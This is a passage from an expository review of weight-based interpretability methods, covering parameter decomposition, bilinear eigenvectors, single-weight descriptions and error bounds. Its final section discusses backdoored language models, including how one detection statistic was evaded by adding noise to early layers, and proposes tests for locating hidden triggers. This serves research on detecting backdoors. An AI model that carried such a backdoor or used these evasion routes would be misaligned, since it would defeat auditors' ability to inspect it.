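R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two words. The middle factor contains only weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues use it to define a static interaction strength for each pair of subcomponents, at each distance and in each attention head. (A head is one of several parts of an attention layer that compute their scores separately.)

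Two adjustments are needed because different vectors can describe the same subcomponent. Doubling u and halving v leaves the matrix uvᵀ unchanged but doubles the middle factor. Multiplying by the lengths of v_q and v_k corrects this using only the weights.

The other ambiguity is the sign. Reversing both vectors also leaves the matrix unchanged:

(−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ

Suppose the middle factor is 3, v_qᵀx is 2 and v_kᵀy is 1, so the pair adds 6 to the attention score. If we flip the signs of both vectors in the query subcomponent, the middle factor becomes −3 and v_qᵀx becomes −2. The pair still adds 6, but someone who looked only at the middle factor would conclude that the pair reduces attention.

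A convention, such as always making the largest entry of v positive, would make the vectors unique, but the analyst would still need to know whether typical inputs have a positive or negative dot product with v. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the sign of each subcomponent's average activation on tokens where it is causally important. They acknowledge that they "cheat slightly" by using this statistic.

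One sign per subcomponent is very little information, but without it the analyst can't tell whether a pair directs attention towards a word or away from it. The average can also mislead. If a subcomponent's activation is +10 on 60% of its uses and −10 on the other 40%, its average is positive, but its interactions have the opposite effect when the activation is negative.

Bilinear layers avoid this problem. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary too, as Pearce and colleagues point out, but the layer squares the eigenvector's dot product with the input, so reversing the eigenvector doesn't change the result. The eigenvalue determines whether the term raises or lowers the output. In attention, x and y are different vectors, so the signs don't cancel.

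The static measure can still reveal useful patterns. In the second layer, the query subcomponent that directs attention to recent tokens also interacts with another key subcomponent, most strongly at longer distances. This key subcomponent is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets, newlines and common words such as "the" and "and". Bushnaq and colleagues infer that the pair helps the model look back to the previous boundary in a sentence or piece of code. This interpretation relies on the passages for the idea of a boundary and mostly on the weights for the dependence on distance.

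Bushnaq and colleagues also used data to compare the information that different heads carry forward. Each head has a matrix that determines what it reads from an earlier word and what it writes at the current one. They gave more weight to directions along which activations vary more, because similarity matters less where there is little or no data. The heads' reading directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. Their writing directions overlapped slightly more than those of random matrices. They consider this weak evidence that the heads collect different information.

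### Interpreting a subcomponent for "there is" and "it is"

Another query subcomponent in the second layer shows that activations alone can suggest a misleading label. It has a large activation on most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remain", but its causal importance on these words is often zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared prompts in which the subcomponent was important with prompts in which it was active but unimportant. It was usually important when the verb followed "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem" or "it appears likely", and usually unimportant when the verb followed a personal pronoun, as in "she is" or "they are".

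The weights then helped explain the difference. The query subcomponent has its strongest distance-dependent interactions with two key subcomponents. One responds to "it", and the other most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". When neither is active on an earlier word, the query subcomponent has little to interact with and barely affects attention.

Further prompts showed that a verb late in a passage sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so the pair detects the two words whether or not they belong together. The static measure could have identified the three subcomponents as a group, but Bushnaq and colleagues needed text to learn which words the subcomponents respond to, and some knowledge of English grammar to see what "there is" and "it appears" have in common.

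### What the analyst already knows

Weight-only interpretation works best when the input or output coordinates have known meanings. For example, Pearce and colleagues made pictures from an image classifier's eigenvectors without using any images, but to interpret them the analyst has to know how the input numbers are arranged as pixels and what digits or clothes look like. If someone shuffled the pixels in the same way for every image and retrained the network, the eigenvectors could work just as well but would look like noise.

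In a language model, listing the words that a writing direction promotes requires only the unembedding and the vocabulary. But in each layer of the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, only two of the six decomposed matrices write directly to the residual stream that the unembedding reads. The other four produce queries, keys, values or neuron inputs, which have different coordinates. Even a subcomponent that writes to the stream may mainly affect later layers, which the list of words would not show.

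An analyst could also compute a first-layer attention subcomponent's activation, including its sign, for all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary without any text. This is possible because the first layer's attention matrices receive a normalised vector for a single token, before any layer has mixed in information from other tokens. But the activations wouldn't show which tokens are common or on which of them the subcomponent is causally important. In later layers, the incoming vectors depend on combinations of tokens, and there are far too many to list.

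| Interpretation | What the weights provide | What the analyst adds |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector shown as a picture | Strength and sign at each pixel | The arrangement of the pixels and what the images show |
| Writing direction compared with the unembedding | Words that the direction promotes or suppresses | The vocabulary, and the sign of typical activations |
| First-layer reading direction compared with the embedding | Activation for every token in the vocabulary | The vocabulary, and which tokens are common |
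| Static interaction between query and key subcomponents | Size of the interaction at each distance | Signs from recorded activations, and what each subcomponent responds to |

An analysis can also mix weights and recorded activations, as Pearce and colleagues did when they interpreted the negation circuit.

### Testing labels by changing the model

If a label is right, changing the subcomponent should change the behaviour the label describes and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this with emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that were active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and ";)" but rarely elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its writing direction with the unembedding direction for "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

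The edit required knowing the sign of the subcomponent's activations, which came from the data. The chosen subcomponent has negative activations on emoticons, so Bushnaq and colleagues had to make the new direction point away from "o". Multiplying it by the negative activation then raised the probability of "o". An analyst with only the weights would have had to guess the sign, and a wrong guess would have lowered the probability of "o".

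They compared the edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that trains a small matrix and adds it to the original weights. They measured how reliably each model predicted "o" after the start of an emoticon and how much its predictions changed elsewhere. LoRAs trained on 947 examples did better than the manual edit both near emoticons and elsewhere. LoRAs trained on ten examples did better than the manual edit near emoticons but worse elsewhere.

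The edit therefore confirms that the subcomponent can control emoticon predictions, but it was not the best way to change them. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked the example and used the first editing method they tried. The manual edit needed no training examples, but finding the subcomponent required text. The LoRA examples also came from passages where the subcomponent was important, so the fine-tuning relied on VPD to find emoticons.

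The German-language experiment mentioned earlier tested a label more thoroughly. A Goodfire researcher selected 16 subcomponents related to German and fine-tuned only their strengths, aiming to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving English. This succeeded, but it often damaged French, Spanish and Italian too, because the text meant to protect other abilities was accidentally all in English.

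The labels suggested a reason, since most of the 16 referred to foreign languages in general and only one mentioned German alone. When the researcher fine-tuned only the strength of the German-only subcomponent, the best solutions reversed its sign and left French and Spanish almost unharmed. A LoRA restricted to the same weight matrix still damaged both languages, so the choice of matrix doesn't explain the difference.

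Italian still got worse, which wouldn't be expected from the label. A brief look at the passages that activate the subcomponent suggested that it isn't purely German. The label was accurate enough to improve the edit, but the researcher discovered its error only by testing the model on Italian, and could have missed harm to a language that wasn't tested.

The single-number edit also needed only about four German tokens to reduce German predictions to random guessing while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1. The LoRAs that changed every matrix needed 32 tokens. But the comparison favours the subcomponent, because VPD had already processed a lot of German text and the labelling had used further examples. The experiment also didn't include an SAE-based edit, which would have had similar advantages.

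### When a simple explanation leaves too much out

An explanation can be easy to understand and pass a basic test while omitting most of the computation. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that produce this prediction by themselves, with a higher probability of 0.895. The subcomponents' labels suggest a simple explanation, in which one pathway carries the information that a princess is female and another detects that a pronoun may follow the verb.

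The six subcomponents also passed a test in which random masks left the others partly on, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.969. But when an adversary chose how much of each other subcomponent to leave on, that probability fell below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues then searched for a set that would better withstand such ablations and ended up with 150 subcomponents, which they do not claim to understand fully. The two pathways are still part of the computation, since removing one subcomponent from the female pathway changes the model's top prediction to "his". But the other subcomponents matter too, partly because they suppress alternative predictions.

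Weight-sparse models may have the same problem. Gao and colleagues found small, readable circuits in their models by removing everything a task didn't seem to need. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori replicated their main results but found evidence that these circuits don't reflect how the models perform the tasks.

### Describing weights one at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, try to describe single weights without first choosing a task. Each component is one of the model's original weights, so they need neither data nor a decomposition method to define it, but their interpretations come entirely from text.

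Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied two sparse models, in which 98% to 99% of the weights are zero, and two ordinary dense ones. For each sampled nonzero weight, they ran the model with and without it and found the tokens where its predictions changed most. They then gave a language model these tokens, with up to eight tokens on either side, and had it write short Python functions meant to identify where the weight matters. One function checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". They generated 100 candidate functions for each weight and kept the best.

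To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired:

recovery = 1 − (remaining increase in loss) / (increase in loss without the weight)

They also computed the inverse, which is the recovery when the weight is restored only where the function is false. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function is true reduces that increase to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the function is false reduces the increase to 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1, so the score is 0.9.

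A description passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function is true for at most half the tokens. Without this limit, a function that is always true would get a perfect score. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each chosen function on new text of the same kind. In a stricter test, they used ten more samples and required the average score to be reliably high.

| Model | Described weights, one new sample | Described weights, ten new samples |
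|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on the Pile | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages refer to nonzero weights. The paper's abstract reports that 12% to 31% of weights have a single short description, which matches neither column. A conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports 17% to 35% for the sparse models, consistent with the test on one new sample. The sparse models' advantage over dense models is clearer than any exact percentage. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the sparse models still had higher rates than the dense ones.

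Some results also depend on what information a description can use. One weight in the Python model makes it less likely to close a quotation too early. Functions that could check only the current token scored −0.98 at best, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing the functions to check up to eight previous tokens raised the score to 0.83. Other weights may count as uninterpretable here because their roles, though easy to describe in English, are hard to express as a short test on nearby tokens.

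Describing individual weights can reveal details that a label for a whole neuron would leave out. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers, and some of its nine nonzero input weights matter for numbers with one, two or three digits. In the sparse story model, a neuron that responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered" also has weights that suppress it on "thought" and "believed".

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge that their descriptions cover when a weight matters but not what it computes. They tested the descriptions only on new text similar to the original, and leave open whether they would hold for other kinds of text. The function that checks for "import" or "from" accounts for essentially all of its weight's measured effect on Python code, but it doesn't explain how the weight changes the prediction, and the weight could also matter in other kinds of text.

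## What can each method say about inputs nobody has tried?

The only property of a parameter decomposition that holds for every input is that the components sum to the network's weights. In VPD this sum is exact, so the decomposed network with all components fully on gives the same output as the original on any input. But random components could also have the right sum, so this property doesn't help an analyst find out which components a new input needs. The analyst has to rely on the causal importance function to predict them, and its predictions may be wrong on unfamiliar inputs and can be checked only by running the network on those inputs.

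The weights limit how much an ablation can change the output of a single matrix. If the removed subcomponents sum to a matrix R, removing them changes the output for an activation vector a by Ra. The length of this change is at most σ‖a‖, where σ is the largest singular value of R. Computing σ requires no data, but the limit is unlikely to be useful. VPD marks about 98% of the live subcomponents as unneeded at a typical position, so R contains most of the original matrix, and σ is probably close to that matrix's largest singular value. Later layers can also amplify or cancel the change.

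### How wrong a shortened bilinear formula can be

For a bilinear layer, the output along a chosen direction equals the full sum over eigenvectors on every input. Keeping only a few terms gives a shorter explanation, and linear algebra gives a bound on the error.

Number the eigenvalues by absolute value, largest first, and keep the first k terms. The error is the sum of the dropped terms:

error = λₖ₊₁(qₖ₊₁ᵀx)² + λₖ₊₂(qₖ₊₂ᵀx)² + …

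No dropped eigenvalue has a larger absolute value than λₖ₊₁. The error is therefore at most |λₖ₊₁| times the sum of the squared projections onto the dropped eigenvectors. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared projections onto all of them add up to ‖x‖², the squared length of the input. The dropped ones can't add up to more than that, so

|error| ≤ |λₖ₊₁| · ‖x‖²

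An input that points exactly along qₖ₊₁ reaches this limit, but the error is far smaller for most inputs. For example, an analyst might keep two of a layer's four eigenvectors.

| Eigenvalue | Projection of the input | Contribution | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| −2 | 2 | −8 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| −0.1 | 3 | −0.9 | No |

The full output is −5.4 and the shortened one is −5, so the error is 0.4. The squared length of the input is 1 + 4 + 1 + 9 = 15, which gives a limit of 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, almost 19 times the actual error. The limit is for the worst case, in which the whole input lies along the dropped eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value, and it ignores any cancellation between positive and negative terms. If the input is known, subtracting the part of its squared length that lies along the kept eigenvectors lowers the limit to 0.5 × (15 − 5) =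 5.

The gap is wider in a realistic layer. Suppose the inputs have 512 coordinates and a squared length of 512, as after RMS normalisation, and the dropped eigenvalues are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05. The limit on the error is then 25.6, while the typical error would be about 0.9 if the inputs were normally distributed.

The limit also grows with the square of the input vector's length, so no single limit covers all inputs unless something restricts their length, such as normalisation or the range of pixel values. An image of 784 pixels between 0 and 1 has a squared length of at most 784, although real digits are mostly black, so their squared length is far lower.

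Even a loose limit can sometimes show which class the full layer scores higher. Suppose an analyst decomposes the difference between a classifier's scores for "5" and "6", and the shortened formula puts "5" ahead by 30. If the limit is 25.6, the full layer must also score "5" higher. The same would be true of any image with a lead that large, including images nobody has tried.

The argument is much weaker for two layers. Let y be the vector that enters a second bilinear layer, and suppose that shortening the first layer's formula changes it by e. The second layer's output becomes

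(y + e)ᵀQ(y + e) = yᵀQy + 2yᵀQe + eᵀQe

so it can change by as much as |λ₁|(2‖y‖‖e‖ + ‖e‖²), where λ₁ is now the second layer's largest eigenvalue. With |λ₁| = 2, ‖y‖ = 10 and ‖e‖ = 1, an error of length 1 could become an error of 42. A few more layers would make the limit too large to be useful, and standard attention layers don't fit the formula at all.

Pearce and colleagues suggest such bounds may be possible but don't prove one for any of their models. In a deep language model, such a bound would apply only to the chosen output direction, which usually comes from an SAE.

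### Image attacks built from the weights

The same expansion shows that adding a fixed pattern m to an image x changes the score by 2xᵀQm + mᵀQm. The second term doesn't involve the image, so an analyst can use the weights to design a pattern that makes it large.

Pearce and colleagues used eigenvectors to build such patterns, which they call adversarial masks, for their digit classifier. (These masks are images, unrelated to VPD's ablation masks.) They built the masks without any training and without running the network on any input.

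Adding an eigenvector to the image works poorly, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. For example, if one eigenvector is (1, 0) and another is (0.6, 0.8), adding the first to an image raises the image's projection onto the second by 0.6. Pearce and colleagues therefore computed the pseudoinverse of ten of the top positive eigenvectors. This gives one pattern for each eigenvector, with a projection of 1 onto that eigenvector and 0 onto the others. In this example, the pattern for the first eigenvector is (1, −0.75).

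They then tested the masks on images. Adding a mask built from an eigenvector for the digit 3 made the network misclassify many other digits as 3s, even though the mask doesn't look like a 3. Accuracy fell much less when they shuffled the mask's pixels at random, so the arrangement of the pixels mattered as well as their brightness. The mask worked even though they had trained the network with random noise to make it more robust.

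The images were necessary because the term 2xᵀQm depends on them. If an image has a projection of −2 onto an eigenvector and the mask adds 1, the squared projection falls from 4 to 1, so the mask weakens the response it should strengthen. The weights show that a mask can have a strong effect, but not how many real digits will be classified differently because of it.

In another version, Pearce and colleagues attacked a network they had trained without noise, whose eigenvectors had large values near the edge of the image. They restricted the mask to edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of samples, and the mask still caused misclassifications. Choosing those pixels required statistics from the dataset, so this attack wasn't built from the weights alone. It is still good evidence that eigenvectors can reveal how a network will respond to inputs that its training data hardly covered,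 though the network was small and its output directions were known.

### VPD on new text of a familiar kind

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their decomposition on validation text, which comes from the same collection as the training text but wasn't used to train the model. They removed the delta component and compared several ways of masking the subcomponents. The last column shows how much of its original training the model needed to reach the same loss.

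| What stays on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each in proportion to its causal importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The causal importance function therefore works reasonably well on new passages from a familiar source. But the loss increases are larger than they look. As the last column shows, a model that keeps only the subcomponents with importance above 0.5 predicts text no better than the original model did after 8% of its training.

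The decomposition held up less well when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging permitted ablations. They used a batch of 128 passages of 512 tokens each and applied the same ablation strengths to the whole batch.

| Steps of the adversary's search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the ablated model is much worse than random guessing, even though the adversary could remove only what the causal importance function had marked as unneeded.

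This result weakens the explanation. If removing supposedly unneeded subcomponents can ruin the output, some of them contribute to it, at least in combination. The result doesn't mean that the original network would fail on new text, because in normal use the network runs with all its weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is the wrong goal, partly because an unrestricted adversary could add up the small interference between unrelated circuits. They propose a standard based on the ablations people will want to make and the data they will make them on. Suppose someone wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology by removing subcomponents that matter only in biology texts. The removed set is very unlikely to line up with the interference on some unrelated input. If it did, the model would misbehave on that input and probably on few others. On this view, an explanation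 that leaves out the interference is mostly faithful and much shorter.

The argument is reasonable for editing a model, but it doesn't fully excuse these results. The adversary had to use the same ablations across the batch, so it couldn't tailor them to one passage, yet it still caused enormous damage on average. A further test would be to apply the ablations found on one batch to another. Equal damage there would suggest a systematic flaw in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't know how much robustness is enough, and they expect that better adversaries in training could increase it substantially.

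The practical standard is also harder to apply to unfamiliar inputs, because it requires knowing which data matter. The adversary can't change the text, so the results don't show whether the same subcomponents would still be unneeded on text from a source outside the Pile, or on text written to trigger a hidden behaviour.

### Small circuits that pass an easy test

The six subcomponents that predict "her" in "The princess lost her crown" also seemed to work on a new input. Bushnaq and colleagues changed "princess" to "lady" and ran the model with only those six subcomponents, at the same positions. The model still predicted "her", with a probability of 0.895. This result alone does not show that the six subcomponents are the model's general method for choosing the pronoun.

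But when random masks left the other subcomponents partly on, the probability of "her" was only 0.275 for "lady", compared with 0.969 for "princess". The circuit had already failed against an adversary on the original sentence. Using random masks to choose the circuit produced a set of 14 subcomponents that failed just as badly. Even the set of 150 selected with an adversary was only partly robust, with the probability of "her" falling from 0.999 under random masks to 0.443 under attack.

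A second case shows that running a circuit alone can mislead. After "<u,v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found 158 subcomponents involved in this prediction, including five in the output matrix of the second attention layer. When they removed these five and ran only the rest of the circuit, the probability of ">" stayed close to 1, as if the five didn't matter. But removing the subcomponents of that matrix from the original model, at the same position, lowered the probability to 0.015. An adversary exposed the problem by reducing the probability in the circuit to 0.021.

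A circuit that works on one or two new sentences has therefore passed a very weak test. A better test would vary the sentence and the ablations together, because the drop from 0.969 to 0.275 appeared only when both changed.

### Tests on unfamiliar data

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose parameters partly because, they say, activation-based explanations make it hard to predict how a model will behave on a different distribution from the one studied. There seems to be no published test of whether a full parameter decomposition does better.

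The closest evidence comes from targeted parameter decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested their CSS-only model on The Stack, a source-code collection separate from the Pile. It matched the original model fairly closely on CSS, which shows that the subcomponents still work after a mild change of source.

Some individual subcomponents were also very specific to CSS. One was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing it or others like it harmed predictions for CSS and left predictions for other languages unchanged.

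In their experiment with "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", they chose the subcomponents using the two phrases alone. After they exchanged the subcomponents' writing directions, the model also gave the swapped completions when the phrases appeared inside ordinary code. This is encouraging, although the ordinary text used in training probably contained similar code.

In another experiment, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number and randomly switched off each of its two attention layers 40% of the time, which forced it to learn the copying twice. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents and left the duplicates in the catch-all component. An explanation with this gap could fail on a new input that disables the main mechanism but not its backup.

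### What a test with a hidden trigger would need

A more demanding test would hide a behaviour in a model on purpose, with a trigger phrase that the analyst's data don't contain. Researchers call this a backdoor. Work outside the decomposition literature suggests that backdoors often leave visible traces in the weights:

- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a statistic that uses only a fine-tuned model's weights and ranks every token in the vocabulary. In 14 of 14 ordinary cases, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But it failed in all 16 cases where the attacker avoided changing the early layers that it examines and filled them with other changes. Random noise was enough for this, and the backdoor still worked every time.
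- *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model trained to answer questions about the weights of small transformers. It saw about 4,400 models with deliberate faults during training, none of them with a backdoor. It could still tell models with backdoors from clean ones, with scores between 0.74 and 0.89 for four types of attack. The score is the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 would be guessing.

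Neither method splits a network into components, so these results don't show that VPD or an eigendecomposition would isolate the mechanism behind a trigger. One could test this with the design of *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026), which studies backdoors with SAEs. It compares a clean model and a poisoned one, each with and without the trigger in the input, and measures how strongly each model favours the attacker's chosen answer over the correct one. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this comparison.

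| | Ordinary input | Input with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | −4 | −3.5 |
| Poisoned model | −3.8 | 5 |

The total shift, from −4 to 5, is 9. The trigger alone accounts for 0.5 of it and the poisoned weights alone for 0.2. The remaining 8.3 appears only when both are present. A decomposition would have located the backdoor if removing a few components eliminated most of this 8.3 and changed little else.

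To test VPD, the researchers would decompose the poisoned model using only text without the trigger, since a real auditor wouldn't know the trigger. The mechanism could then end up in the delta component or in a subcomponent that VPD counts as dead, as happens with other unused weights. The researchers would need to check whether the mechanism forms a separate piece and whether the causal importance function marks that piece as needed when the trigger appears. An auditor would also have to pick that piece out from thousands of others without knowing the trigger.

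Repeating the decomposition with the trigger in one token per million, and then one per thousand, would show how much exposure to the trigger VPD needs. The researchers would also have to use several random seeds and decompose the clean model for comparison, because VPD's subcomponents vary between runs even on the same data.

For a classifier with one bilinear layer, the weights can sometimes rule out a trigger. With Q written in terms of pixels, the expansion above shows that adding a pattern m to an image x changes a score by at most |λ₁|(2‖x‖‖m‖ + ‖m‖²). Suppose the trigger is a single pixel that changes from black to white, so ‖m‖ = 1, and that ‖x‖ is at most 8. Raising a score by 10 would then require an eigenvalue with an absolute value of at least 10/17, or about 0.59. If every eigenvalue is smaller than that in absolute value, no such pixel exists. If some are larger, the check is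 inconclusive, because ordinary pen strokes may also need large eigenvalues. The analyst would then have to look through the eigenvectors for a pattern that doesn't belong in a digit.
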